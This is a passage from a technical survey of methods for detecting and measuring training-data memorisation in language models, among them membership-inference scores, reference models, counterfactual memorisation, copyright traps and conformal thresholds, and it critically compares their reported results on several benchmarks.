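| Almost certain (0.95) | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
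| Clear favourite (0.5) | −0.69 | 1.96 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Unlikely (0.05) | −3.00 | −2.80 | −4.36 | −2.90 |

All three self-comparisons score the clear favourite higher than the almost certain token, while raw probability does the reverse. This reduces the score for predictable text such as the opening of a link or the tenth copy of a phrase. But an almost certain token gets the same low score when it is part of a perfectly memorised phone number. The heavy penalty in the last row applies when the model confidently predicted a different token. Self-comparisons can show that a text fits the model's predictions unusually well, but they can't show why it does.

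### Labels based on dates

Many published results for these scores come from benchmarks that label texts by date. These benchmarks count texts from before a model's training cut-off as members and texts from after its release as non-members. WikiMIA uses Wikipedia pages about events, BookMIA uses books, and Zhang and colleagues' PatentMIA uses Chinese patents.

Min-K% averaged an AUC of 0.72 in its original tests, 7.4% better than perplexity. The next table gives some of Zhang and colleagues' results, with the share of members found at a 5% false positive rate in parentheses.

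| Score | GPT-3, BookMIA | Baichuan-13B, PatentMIA | Llama-13B, WikiMIA | GPT-NeoX-20B, WikiMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.635 (22.4%) | 0.608 (16.6%) | 0.678 (21.6%) | 0.707 (18.0%) |
| zlib | 0.537 (19.2%) | 0.634 (15.9%) | 0.697 (18.7%) | 0.723 (22.3%) |
| Min-K% | 0.639 (20.3%) | 0.643 (17.0%) | 0.715 (20.1%) | 0.756 (21.6%) |
| Min-K%++ | – | 0.625 (13.0%) | 0.838 (38.1%) | 0.754 (24.5%) |
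| DC-PDD | 0.725 (33.6%) | 0.699 (26.4%) | 0.697 (23.0%) | 0.766 (31.7%) |

Min-K%++ is far ahead on Llama-13B but no better than Min-K% on GPT-NeoX. DC-PDD does best on the books and patents. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since WikiMIA has only 250 texts in its 128-word version and 82 in its 256-word version. The 128-word version has 125 non-members, so a 5% false positive rate allows about six false alarms.

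A larger problem is that the two groups differ in more than membership. The PatentMIA members appeared before January 2023, while the non-members have priority dates after March 2024. The later patents will contain newer products and technical terms, which are harder for an older model to predict regardless of which earlier patents it trained on. A score can therefore separate the groups by detecting new subjects. Correcting for word frequency might strengthen this effect, because new terms tend to be rare in an older collection of text.

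MIMIR, a benchmark built from the Pile, tries to avoid the problem. *Gap-K%* (2026) describes it as having minimal differences between members and non-members, and so as harder than WikiMIA. In *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), tests on text from the Pile gave these ranges of AUC:

| Source | Min-K% | Min-K%++ |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.501–0.575 | 0.495–0.603 |
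| General web pages | 0.507–0.527 | 0.503–0.542 |
| PubMed Central | 0.511–0.546 | 0.501–0.551 |
| GitHub | 0.736–0.830 | 0.512–0.815 |

On Wikipedia, Min-K% scored between 0.67 and 0.76 in Zhang and colleagues' date-based tests but no more than 0.575 here. The models and passages differ, so the drop does not measure the effect of dates exactly, but it is large enough to suggest that much of the earlier success came from differences between old and new pages.

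GitHub stands out in both columns. Code may be easier to memorise because it is heavily copied, but the members and non-members might also differ in how repetitive they are, as in Chang and colleagues' test. A high AUC on code alone is therefore weak evidence that a score can be used to identify memorised passages in general.

### Matched texts and window-based voting

Chen and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because they took members and non-members from the same collections before fine-tuning the models. They also checked the match with a classifier that looked only at which words each text contained. Its AUC was between 0.49 and 0.51 on all eleven datasets, so vocabulary gave it no useful information about membership. These are their results for Pythia-2.8B on synthetic lessons in the style of Khan Academy:

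| Score | AUC | Members found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 0.499 | 1.1% |
| Log-loss | 0.568 | 1.7% |
| DC-PDD | 0.567 | 1.5% |
| zlib | 0.583 | 1.9% |
| Min-K% | 0.595 | 2.4% |
| Min-K%++ | 0.596 | 2.2% |
| Ratio to the original model | 0.703 | 3.7% |
| Window-based voting | 0.837 | 14.6% |

When members and non-members are matched by date and subject, correcting the target model's own score raises the AUC by at most about 0.03, and DC-PDD loses its advantage. Adding the original model as a reference helps much more. The lessons probably contain few loops or licences, so this is not a demanding test of corrections for repetition. The results do show that the large gains on dated benchmarks do not carry over to ordinary prose.

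The best score came from Chen and colleagues' window votes. For a text of *n* tokens and a window of *w* tokens, the share of votes for membership is

$$T(w)=\frac{1}{n-w+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-w+1}\mathbf{1}\left[\sum_{j=i}^{i+w-1}\big(\ell^{\text{ref}}_j-\ell^{\text{target}}_j\big)>0\right]$$

Here ℓ is the log-loss on one token, and the bracket equals 1 when the target has the lower total loss. The final score is the average of *T* over ten window sizes from 2 to 40 tokens.

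Along with the average AUC of 0.839, the paper reports that voting found 14.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 5.2% for the strongest earlier method. Averaging its results for the individual datasets gives slightly different figures, with an AUC of 0.844 and 13.0% of members found, compared with 0.749 and 5.9% for the best competitor. Voting therefore finds a little more than twice as many members by the individual results, rather than nearly three times as many by the reported averages.

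Even at the higher rate, many flags are false alarms when members are rare. In the collection of 100,000 documents with 1,000 members, finding 14.6% of the members gives 146 correct flags alongside the 990 false alarms. Only 13% of flagged documents would be members, compared with 5% for the earlier method.

Both the voting and the reference model contribute to the method's improvement over plain loss. On the Khan Academy lessons, replacing votes with the size of the loss difference reduced the AUC to 0.705, and removing the reference model reduced it to 0.569, about the same as plain loss. The method also needs enough text to vote on, with an AUC of only 0.606 on 64-token extracts, compared with about 0.83 on 512 tokens.

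The reference model has to be close to the model the target was fine-tuned from. Replacing the original Pythia-2.8B with the 1.4-billion-parameter version lowered the AUC to 0.774. With GPT-J-6B, a model from another family, the AUC was 0.673, slightly worse than the simple ratio's 0.685. The researchers attribute this partly to different tokenisers. The result therefore applies best to fine-tuning text when the model's starting version is available, and less well to text from the original training.

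### Thousands of reference models

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough labelled test for original training in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. To test whether simple scores fail because they lack good baselines or because membership leaves little trace, they trained more than 4,000 reference models with the GPT-2 design and 10 million to 1 billion parameters. The training text came from C4, a large collection of web pages, and the largest experiment used 100 million examples.

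Each model trained on a random half of the available examples. Any given text was therefore in the training data of about half the reference models and missing from the rest, so members and non-members did not differ systematically in date or subject. The researchers used a method called LiRA, which fits one normal distribution to the text's losses under the models that trained on it and another to its losses under the models that did not. The score is the ratio

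$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{p_{\text{in}}(\ell_{\text{target}}(x))}{p_{\text{out}}(\ell_{\text{target}}(x))}$$

A value above 1 means that the target's loss looks more like that of a model trained on the text than that of a model that was not. This baseline is far better than a general estimate of difficulty because it accounts for the text's own stock phrases, counting and repetition. The models that did not train on the text predict exactly the same words.

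With 128 reference models and one pass through a training set of standard size, the best AUC was 0.699, for an 85-million-parameter target model. The billion-parameter target reached only 0.553. In a test on a 140-million-parameter model, increasing the number of reference models from four to 64 raised the AUC from 0.594 to 0.678, but doubling it from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

Members were easier to tell from non-members when a model had trained on the same data more than once. For a 44-million-parameter model, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass through its data and 0.744 after two passes through half as much data. For the 140-million-parameter model, it was 0.797 after ten passes. At the lowest false positive rates, however, researchers could identify fewer members from that model's later checkpoints than from its earlier ones, a decline that AUC alone did not show.

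Individual decisions were also unstable. Hayes and colleagues retrained models on the same data in different orders and estimated how often the test would correctly identify each member. For many texts, the chance was close to one half, with an average standard deviation of 0.143. The same text could therefore change from "member" to "non-member" because of a random choice made during training. Longer texts and texts seen near the end of training were easier to identify.

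Even the most confident predictions included mistakes. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked highest for one model, 713 were members. Half of all candidates in that test were members. If only 1% of a collection were members, about 2.4% of the texts flagged at the same threshold would be members.

None of the 713 correctly identified texts was practical to extract. The researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. Even the easiest text would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Training had lowered the loss on these texts enough for a careful comparison to detect, but far too little for the model to reproduce them. An AUC from such a test mostly reflects these small reductions in loss, so it is a poor guide to how well the same score would identify a licence, a link or a phone number that the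 model can reproduce in full.

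## Retraining without the passage, and cheaper substitutes

Hayes and colleagues trained thousands of models to decide whether a text was in the training data. Researchers can use a similar set of models to measure how much training on one document changes a model's predictions. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021), Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues call this counterfactual memorisation. (This is not the Zhang of the DC-PDD paper.) They wanted a definition that excluded stock phrases, public knowledge and templates without a hand-written rule for each.

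### Training with and without one document

The score of a document *x* is

$$\text{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{S\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{S\not\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]$$

where *S* is a random subset of the training documents, *A*(*S*) is a model trained on that subset, and *M* measures how well the model predicts *x*. The first average covers subsets that contain the document and the second covers subsets that don't. For *M*, the researchers used the share of tokens for which the model's first choice was correct. If models get 90% of a document's tokens right after training on it and 30% otherwise, it scores 0.6.

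Training a separate pair of models for every document would take far too much computation, and the random differences between two training runs would outweigh the effect of one document. Zhang and colleagues instead trained 400 models for each of three collections (news articles, web pages and English Wikipedia) and used the same 400 to score every document in that collection. Each collection had about 2.1 million documents, and each model trained on a random quarter of them, so any given document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300.

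The models were small, with about 112 million parameters, and went through their data 60 times. They began to overfit after about five passes. On the news articles, they ended up predicting 47.6% of tokens correctly in their training documents and 31.1% in new ones. The difference implies an average memorisation score of about 0.165, which helps in reading these examples:

| News document | Score |
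|---|---|
| Announcement written entirely in capitals | 0.65 |
| Recipe with a list of ingredients | 0.58 |
| Report on a Texas student's suspension | 0.28 |
| Automated notice about new stock options | 0.04 |

Unusual documents, such as tables, lists, text in capitals and mixtures of languages, generally scored highest, followed by reports of specific events. The hardest documents scored low because even models trained on them predicted them poorly, and the easiest because every model predicted them well. A high score doesn't mean that the content is sensitive. The researchers suggest that many of the top-scoring documents are low-quality text that a model can predict only by memorising it.

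### Why one copy of a licence scores near zero

Removing one copy of the MIT licence from a training set leaves thousands of others. Models trained without that copy still learn the licence from the rest, so their average score on it is almost the same as that of models trained with it. The averages are also close for loops and counting, which models can continue whether or not they trained on the document.

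The random subsets make it possible to estimate how quickly the score falls as copies accumulate. Suppose a model gets 90% of a document's tokens right if it trained on at least one copy, and 30% if it trained on none. With *k* copies in the whole collection, a model that missed one copy also missed all the others with probability 0.75 to the power *k* − 1. The score is 0.6 times that probability:

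| Copies in the collection | Chance of missing all the other copies | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.45 |
| 5 | 32% | 0.19 |
| 10 | 7.5% | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.4% | 0.003 |

This simple model assumes that further copies don't help, but real memorisation scores also tend to fall as copies increase. About 38,000 of the news articles had at least one near-duplicate, and among these the correlation between the number of near-duplicates and the memorisation score was −0.39. Most other measures of memorisation rise with the number of copies.

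Retraining without the passage also accounts for near-copies, which counting exact matches misses. The web collection included automatically generated pages saying that a named person was not yet on the site, differing only in the person's name and school. These pages scored between 0.02 and 0.04, although a filter designed to remove near-duplicates had missed them.

But a near-zero score doesn't rule out memorisation. All 400 models could have memorised the licence word for word. The score measures the effect of one document, so an investigator would have to remove all the copies together to find out whether the model learned the licence from its training data. The score also averages over the whole document, so a private phone number on one of those template pages would barely raise the page's score.

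Researchers can also use the same 400 models to help trace a prediction to its source, by measuring how a training document affects predictions of another text rather than of itself. Zhang and colleagues call this counterfactual influence. It is better evidence of a source than a matching string, because it compares models that trained on the document with models that did not. One training article had an influence score of 0.378 on a news article outside the training set that had the same text. For templated text, many similar training documents share the influence, so no single one stands out.

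Retraining without the passage takes too much compute to be practical for large models, and it also requires the training data. Ghosh and colleagues describe an approximation that avoids retraining by using the loss on unseen strings of similar frequency as the baseline. It depends on the two sets of strings being equally predictable, but a security hash and a cookie notice could have the same number of copies and still differ greatly in how predictable they are.

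### Comparing the real prompt with random prompts

Tiwari and colleagues' method, prior-aware memorisation, needs no retraining because it uses the target model as its own baseline. It takes the probability of a suffix *s* after its own prefix *p* and divides it by P(*s*), which by Bayes' rule leaves only the part that comes from the link between the two:

$$\frac{P(s\mid p)}{P(s)}=\frac{P(p\mid s)}{P(p)}$$

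A model gives P(*s* | *p*) directly, but P(*s*) is an average over every prefix that might come before the suffix. Tiwari and colleagues estimate it by giving the model 5,000 random prefixes *q* from the training data:

$$P(s)\approx\frac{1}{5000}\sum_{i=1}^{5000}P(s\mid q_i)$$

If "John Doe" is likely after many unrelated prefixes, P(*s*) is high and the ratio is low.

A passage must pass two tests to count as memorised. First, P(*s* | *p*) must exceed a threshold *m*, which the researchers set to 0.01 for four-token suffixes (about one appearance in 100 attempts) and 0.0001 for 50-token ones (about one in 10,000). Second, the ratio must exceed a threshold *n*, which they set separately for each model by splitting stock messages such as "Thank you for your time and consideration" in half and averaging the ratios.

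The method was checked against retraining for 50 pairs of prefixes and names from Wikipedia text. The names ranged from "Starlicide", which occurred once, to "United States of America", which occurred about 500 times. For each pair, a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model was retrained without that exact pair, but the name was kept wherever it followed other words. The logarithm of the ratio correlated with the effect of removal (Pearson 0.71, Spearman 0.65). That is good enough for a rough ranking, but it leaves about half the variation unexplained.

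They then applied the method to OPT and Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters. In the largest models, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that passed the first test failed the second. Four-token names of people, places and organisations failed most often. Low-scoring examples included "Saginaw Bay" and the Watergate prosecutor Leon Jaworski. High-scoring examples included a computer power supply and a sea zone from what looks like a game file. A web search for the highest-scoring example found only one page.

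These percentages depend heavily on the threshold *n*. The stock messages used to set it are closely tied to their openings, since "time and consideration" is far more likely after "Thank you for your" than after random text. Their ratios may therefore be high, and a few very high ones could dominate the average. A sequence with an uncommon suffix can still fail the test because the suffix is less closely tied to its prefix than in a stock phrase. When the researchers varied *n*, the number of memorised names stayed stable until *n* had fallen by more than half.

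There is much less evidence for 50-token suffixes. The researchers tested 5,000 sequences, but only 4 to 29 counted as memorised, depending on the OPT model and threshold. Very few can have passed even the first test, because the thresholds went down to zero, where the ratio excludes nothing. A percentage based on so few passages is not very informative.

### Strings that supposedly occur once

The researchers also tested 1,000 strings from a 2023 competition in extracting training data from GPT-Neo 1.3B. About 40% of those that passed the first test failed the second. Tiwari and colleagues found this surprising because, they say, each string occurs only once in the Pile. If so, duplication of those strings could not explain why they were common.

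Sources disagree about how the organisers chose the strings. *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* (2023) describes the target as 1-eidetic memorised data, which Carlini and colleagues define as memorised text found in only one training document. *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (2023) reports that the organisers kept only sequences duplicated at least five times. A string repeated within one page could fit both descriptions, but that seems unlikely for a whole set of 15,000. Until someone counts how often each string appears in the training data, the 40% figure is weak evidence that models can complete rare strings by generalising.

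### Why copied documents pass the ratio test

Tiwari and colleagues write that their ratio filters out generic boilerplate, but according to their appendix, the high-scoring sequences include links, heavy formatting, and company terms and conditions that occur several times on the web. One is a list of links to research papers, and another contains part of a shop's refund policy.

The reason is that P(*s*) measures how likely the suffix is after a random prefix, which is not the same as how many copies it has. A name can follow thousands of different phrases. The fifth line of a licence almost always follows the fourth. These invented figures show the difference:

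| Suffix | Probability after its own prefix | Probability after a random prefix | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "John Doe" | 0.2 | 0.002 | 100 |
| Line of a licence | 0.99 | 0.00001 | 99,000 |
| One person's phone number | 0.99 | 0.000000001 | 990 million |

A threshold of 1,000 would remove "John Doe" but keep the licence. The test also fails on repeated phrases, for the same reason it fails on counting sequences. The ratio therefore removes common names much better than it removes loops or copied documents.

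A higher threshold could in principle separate the licence from the phone number, but 5,000 random prefixes are too few to measure such small probabilities reliably. If one prefix in 100,000 leads into that line of the licence, a sample of 5,000 has only about a 5% chance of including one. Without one, the estimate of P(*s*) will usually be much too low and the ratio much too high. Tiwari and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average and that its standard deviation is at most 0.7 percentage points, a limit that is useful for a suffix with a probability of 5% but not for one of 0.001%.

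The values in their appendix are also hard to interpret. A 50-token passage of fiction scores 1.48. If that were a plain ratio of probabilities, the model would be almost as likely to write the passage after random text as after the sentences that precede it. The scores are probably on another scale, so their order is more informative than their size.

The correlation with retraining doesn't show whether the ratio works for boilerplate, because the 50 suffixes were all names. In a second experiment, the researchers inserted up to 60 exact copies of a sentence into the training data, along with altered versions that shared only 20% of its tokens. The ratio again agreed well with retraining, but this time the baseline model had trained on none of the exact copies. Compared with such a baseline, a licence counts as memorised. Zhang and colleagues use the same formula but remove copies at random,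 so the same licence scores near zero.

### Splitting the corpus in half

Someone who controls the training data can get closer to Zhang and colleagues' measure with only two models. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues randomly split a fine-tuning corpus in half and fine-tune one model on each half with the same settings. Each model serves as the reference for the other. The score is the log-likelihood difference *S*, which they call the target reference advantage.

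Anything the two halves share, including subject, style and common boilerplate, should largely cancel out. If a passage has ten copies, the chance that they all land in the same half is about 0.2%. A phone number that appears in only one record lands in only one half, so only one model can memorise it. But a secret that appears in both halves, such as an unreleased product that a company's staff often mention, also cancels out.

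The average score over many random splits equals counterfactual memorisation measured in log-likelihood, with each document present half the time. A single split gives a noisy estimate for any one record, because the score depends on which documents are in each half and on chance differences in training.

The average score also has a familiar meaning. The score of a training document is the reference's loss on it minus the target's. The reference never trained on the document, so its average loss on such documents is its test loss. Both models learned in the same way from the same kind of data, so the target's expected test loss is the same. Therefore

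$$\mathbb{E}[S]=\text{test loss}-\text{training loss}$$

This difference is the generalisation gap, which developers already track to detect overfitting. If a model has a test loss of 2.4 and a training loss of 2.0, the average score is 0.4 nats per token. The average score equals the gap only when it is taken over every token used in training. A small gap doesn't guarantee privacy, since a few memorised phone numbers hardly affect an average over millions of tokens.

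The researchers used three kinds of data:

| Data | Size of each half | What the model might memorise |
|---|---|---|
| Student essays | About 3,270 essays | Names, email addresses, phone numbers and other personal details |
| Invented job applications | Up to 2,198 applicants | An applicant's email, phone number and address |
| Medical case reports | Up to 2,000 cases | Which diagnosis belongs to an invented patient identifier |

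They scored only the sensitive words and made sure the model couldn't copy them from the prompt. For the applications and medical cases, they removed the document and gave the model only the person's identifying details. For the essays, they started the context after the last earlier mention of the same detail, so that a phone number, for example, wouldn't score well just because it had appeared a few lines earlier.

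### What raises memorisation during fine-tuning

One experiment tested whether models memorise answers that they could have worked out from a rule. Each applicant received a portal number calculated from six details in the application, using a rule that the documents never stated. The rule ranged from a small lookup table at the easiest level to a formula with six terms at the hardest. Models learned only the easiest rule. When their validation loss was lowest, they had memorised almost none of the numbers produced by that rule, and more of the numbers at every harder level.

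Training for longer made memorisation worse. In 35 experiments with job applications, the researchers compared the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss with one trained past that point:

| Average result | Lowest validation loss | Longer training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the secret, compared with an unseen one | 2.6 times | 111.6 times |
| Advantage over the reference, per token | 0.84 nats | 4.03 nats |
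| AUC on the secret alone | 0.730 | 0.878 |
| AUC on all tokens | 0.452 | 0.649 |

At the better checkpoint, the model's probability for the secret alone identified members fairly well, while its probability for the full text was slightly worse than guessing.

Smaller training sets also led to more memorisation. With longer training, models gave the secrets about 5,500 times the probability of unseen ones when the training set had 20 applicants, but 2.7 times when it had 2,198. The researchers suggest two reasons: with fewer records, each one has more influence on training, and the model has fewer common patterns to pick up instead.

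A model can memorise a few hard examples more when they are mixed into easy data than when it trains on them alone. Researchers gave 20 applicants a random "favourite number" and put them into a set of 2,000 examples. When they trained on the 20 alone, validation loss stopped improving after one pass. In the mixture, the easy examples kept improving it for about ten passes, so the model also saw the secret numbers about ten times. The relative probability of these numbers ended up 66 times as high as in separate training for a 70-million-parameter model and 15 times as high for a 160-million-parameter one, though results varied widely between runs. In a related test that hid medical cases among other documents, models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters did not show this effect.

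Higher learning rates increased memorisation too, but the size of the effect depended on the baseline. On the medical cases, the researchers measured how well each score separated members from non-members, with 0 being chance and 1 being perfect. The result for plain probability rose from about 0.3 at the lowest learning rate to 0.8 at the highest, while the score that used the other half as a reference stayed near 0.65. Both models had trained at the same rate, so much of the rise in confidence cancelled out. Someone relying on probability alone would have concluded that memorisation had more than doubled.

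Model size had no consistent effect when training stopped at the lowest validation loss. With longer training, larger models memorised more.

### Whether copied strings were easier to begin with

Studies that count copies in a training corpus can't randomise which text gets copied. Text with many copies may be simpler than text with few, which would lower its perplexity even without memorisation. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues avoided this problem in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) by inserting text at random. They put a different "trap" sequence into each of 7,500 public-domain books, then included the books in the training data of CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens. They compared these traps with non-members, which were sequences made in the same way but left out of training.

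The model was surprisingly hard to catch. The table shows AUCs for plain loss and for the ratio of its loss to that of Llama 2 7B:

| Length and number of insertions | Loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens, 100 times | 0.520 | 0.521 |
| 50 tokens, 1,000 times | 0.562 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens, 100 times | 0.562 | 0.639 |
| 100 tokens, 1,000 times | 0.611 | 0.748 |

The reference model helped most with the longest and most repeated traps.

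Traps with higher perplexity under Llama 2 were easier to detect. For 100-token traps inserted 1,000 times, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable traps to about 0.8 for the least predictable. Across ten perplexity groups, the correlation between perplexity and AUC was 0.715.

Meeus and colleagues then looked at 100-token strings that occur naturally between 6 and 1,024 times in the Pile. Strings with more copies tended to have lower perplexity under both Llama 2 and CroissantLLM, although neither model was explicitly trained on the Pile. This suggests that some of the link between copies and low perplexity comes from the kind of text people copy. The evidence isn't conclusive, because strings common in the Pile are probably common in other collections too, and both models may have memorised them from those.

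The paper infers that the frequently copied strings are easier to memorise. But the predictable traps in its own experiments were harder to identify, which suggests the opposite, at least for detection. Either way, a study that only compares rare and common strings can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of wording. The same objection applies to the link between copies and low loss in Pythia's training data.

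### Predicting memorisation before fine-tuning

A passage can also have low perplexity before the training run that makes the model memorise it. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) tried to predict which passages a model would memorise during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned models on a million sequences from each of six sources, including emails, chatbot conversations, books and code. A sequence counted as memorised if the fine-tuned model, given its first 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly. They excluded sequences the original model could already reproduce, so that the rest reflected the effect of fine-tuning.

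A classifier trained on the results of one run predicted what future runs would memorise. Its inputs were how well the text compressed, how predictable it was to the original model, and how much one training step on it would lower the loss. For Pythia 1.4B, the AUC ranged from 0.900 on conversations to 0.999 on books. On average, the memorised sequences already had lower perplexity than the others before fine-tuning.

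This seems to conflict with the copyright traps, where high perplexity made detection easier, but the two studies measured different things. If a passage is already predictable, a small fall in loss can be enough for the model to reproduce it exactly, so the model's loss differs little from a reference model's. The loss on a surprising passage can fall much further without the model being able to reproduce it exactly. Subtracting a baseline may therefore miss some of the text that a model is most likely to output.

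Borkar and colleagues conclude that duplicated and templated text drives much of the memorisation in emails and conversations. The overall memorisation rate was 4.59% for emails and 4.09% for conversations, compared with 0.015% for general web pages. When the researchers kept duplicates in the data, compressed size and duplicate counts were enough to predict memorisation in conversations with an AUC of about 0.95. For emails, the AUC was about 0.88 in two of the three model families. Compressed size alone was a weak predictor, with AUCs between 0.46 and 0.78 across all the models and sources, so zlib compression cannot replace a search for copies.

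Overlap within the fine-tuning data helps explain which sequences the model memorised. The researchers matched memorised sequences with unmemorised ones that had similar starting losses and responded similarly to one training step. They counted how often the eight-token strings in each suffix occurred elsewhere in the data. In one group of conversations, the median count was about 5,100 for memorised sequences and 105 for unmemorised ones.

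Emails were an exception for Pythia, because unmemorised emails had more overlap than memorised ones. The researchers think this is because headers, disclaimers and forwarded text put the same short strings in both groups. When they counted 32-token strings instead, the memorised emails had more overlap. Two emails can therefore have short matches because they use the same template, even if the model can't reproduce either one.

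The classifier can also reduce memorisation. Removing the 10% of sequences with the highest predicted risk lowered the memorisation rate of Qwen 2.5 1.5B from 3.72% to 1.87% on code and from 4.87% to 2.90% on conversations. Removing a random 10% of the code lowered it only to 3.65%. Removing sequences by predicted risk raised perplexity on new text from the same source only slightly, by at most 1.6%.

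These predictions are much less useful for examining a finished model, because the classifier estimates how easily a model would memorise a sequence if it trained on it. A sequence can have a high predicted risk without having been in the training data. Excluding what the original model could reproduce also doesn't remove all boilerplate. For example, a company's standard email footer may be new to the original model and occur thousands of times in the fine-tuning data. It would count as memorised and probably rank above a phone number that occurs once.

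## Setting the threshold with comparable text from outside the training data

A ranked list of passages needs a cutoff to separate the memorised ones from the rest. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) sets this cutoff by measuring how well the model predicts comparable text that it did not train on. A passage counts as memorised only if the model gives it a higher probability than almost all of that text. AUC supplies no cutoff because it summarises the whole ranking, and prior-aware memorisation takes its cutoff from the average of a few stock messages, with no known error rate.

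One of their experiments shows why a high success rate on training data proves little by itself. They asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data word for word, and it repeated 70.1% of them correctly. It also repeated 70.6% of 3,000 passages from pages newer than its training data. Carlini and colleagues had excluded prompts that contain the passage to be repeated by allowing only short prompts. Using the newer passages as a baseline makes that rule unnecessary, because copying from the prompt works equally well on both groups.

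The same problem can affect more serious methods. Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) search for a string of tokens that makes a model produce a target sentence, and count the sentence as memorised if the string is shorter than the sentence. Cooper and colleagues used a slightly looser version on Llama 2 13B and succeeded with both Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take" and a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained. The string they found for Brunson's remark contained several of its words.

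### The conformal test

The test uses the passages under investigation, called candidates, and a set of passages from outside the training data, called controls. The controls should come from the same kind of source as the candidates and have the same format and length. The investigator gives the model the prefix of each passage and calculates the probability of its suffix. This score is the product of the probabilities of the suffix's tokens, so it falls as the suffix gets longer, which is one reason the lengths have to match.

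For a candidate *s* and *N* controls *W*₁ to *W*ₙ, the p-value is

$$\hat p(s)=\frac{1+\#\{i:\text{score}(W_i)\ge \text{score}(s)\}}{N+1}$$

The candidate's p-value is its position from the top in a ranking of the candidate and the controls together, divided by the number of passages in that ranking. The candidate counts as memorised if its p-value is no higher than the false positive rate α that the investigator chose in advance.

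Suppose there are 99 controls and the investigator accepts a false positive rate of 5%. The six highest control scores are 0.02, 0.008, 0.003, 0.001, 0.0004 and 0.0001. Three candidates then come out as follows:

| Candidate | Score | Controls scoring at least as high | p-value | Memorised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact details | 0.3 | 0 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Stock sentence | 0.002 | 3 | 0.04 | Yes |
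| Ordinary sentence | 0.0002 | 5 | 0.06 | No claim |

A candidate passes only if it scores strictly higher than the fifth-highest control, so the threshold here is 0.0004. In general, the threshold is the *K*th-highest control score, where *K* is α(*N* + 1) rounded down.

If a candidate is a non-member of the same kind as the 99 controls, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. Its chance of landing in the top five is therefore 5%, whatever the distribution of scores. The strictest test possible with 99 controls has a false positive rate of 1% and requires the candidate to rank first. A 0.1% test needs at least 999 controls.

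This guarantee is an average over all the sets of controls the investigator might have drawn, so a particular set can give a threshold that is too low. With 99 independently drawn controls and a 5% test, the actual false positive rate would be between about 1.7% and 10% for 95% of possible sets. With 5,000 controls and a 0.1% test, the range is 0.03% to 0.2%.

The model may still have memorised a candidate that fails the test, but in a way that this prompt does not reveal.

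LiRA, the method that Hayes and colleagues used, compares one text's loss under many models. The conformal test compares many texts under one model, so it needs no extra training, but it cannot adjust for how predictable a particular candidate is. This matters for generic text. If the controls are ordinary articles, a count from 1 to 100 or a repeated phrase will have a much lower loss than they do. The guarantee still holds because such texts are rare among non-members comparable to the controls, but they are likely to make up many of the false positives.

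Cooper and colleagues argue that matched controls deal with loops of repeated text, since another loop would score just as high. In their informal check, Llama 3.1 70B continued repetitions of both "I love you" and the nonsense phrase "green pizza telescope" with high probability. But the argument requires comparing loops with loops, so an investigator with a mixed list would have to sort it by type first or use a score that already allows for predictability, such as the difference from a reference model. The ranking argument works for any score the investigator fixes in advance.

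### Wikipedia passages and suffix length

The main experiment used the base version of OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. The candidates were 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data ends. The controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. The researchers gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and had it continue with the most probable token at each step.

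| Suffix | Members reproduced | False positive floor | Floor as a share of members reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

The floor is the false positive rate that can be certified from the controls. It is calculated by adding one to the number of controls the model reproduced, which gives 91 at 10 tokens and one at 50. A test on training data alone would have counted all of the 7.54% as memorisation, although about a quarter of it is no more than the model achieves on new text. The comparison does not show which reproduced passages belong to that quarter.

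The true share could be higher, because the controls are newer than the candidates. If newer text is harder to predict, as in the benchmarks that label texts by date, the floor is too low. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that such a mismatch can raise the real false positive rate above the certified one.

With a one-token suffix, the model predicted the suffix correctly for 65% of members and 58% of controls. The difference was largest with three tokens, at about 10 percentage points, but the certified false positive rate at that length was about 22%.

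These results weaken any study that relies on short matches, such as the six-token windows from Pythia. Cooper's *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) criticises *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a study which reported that fine-tuned models reproduce large parts of copyrighted books. The study counted runs of five or more words, while the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Its prompts were detailed plot summaries, which might supply some of the matching words, and it included no test on books from outside the training data. Cooper wrote the critique after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about using the study as evidence.

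Exact reproduction is a yes-or-no score, so it allows only one threshold. The researchers therefore also calculated the probability of each suffix when the model samples from its 40 most probable tokens at each step. This let them compare the two lengths at the same false positive rate, 0.1%:

| Suffix | Threshold probability | Equivalent perplexity | Members above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
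| 10 tokens | 0.95 | 1.005 | 1.16% |
| 50 tokens | 0.0000089 | 1.26 | 2.74% |

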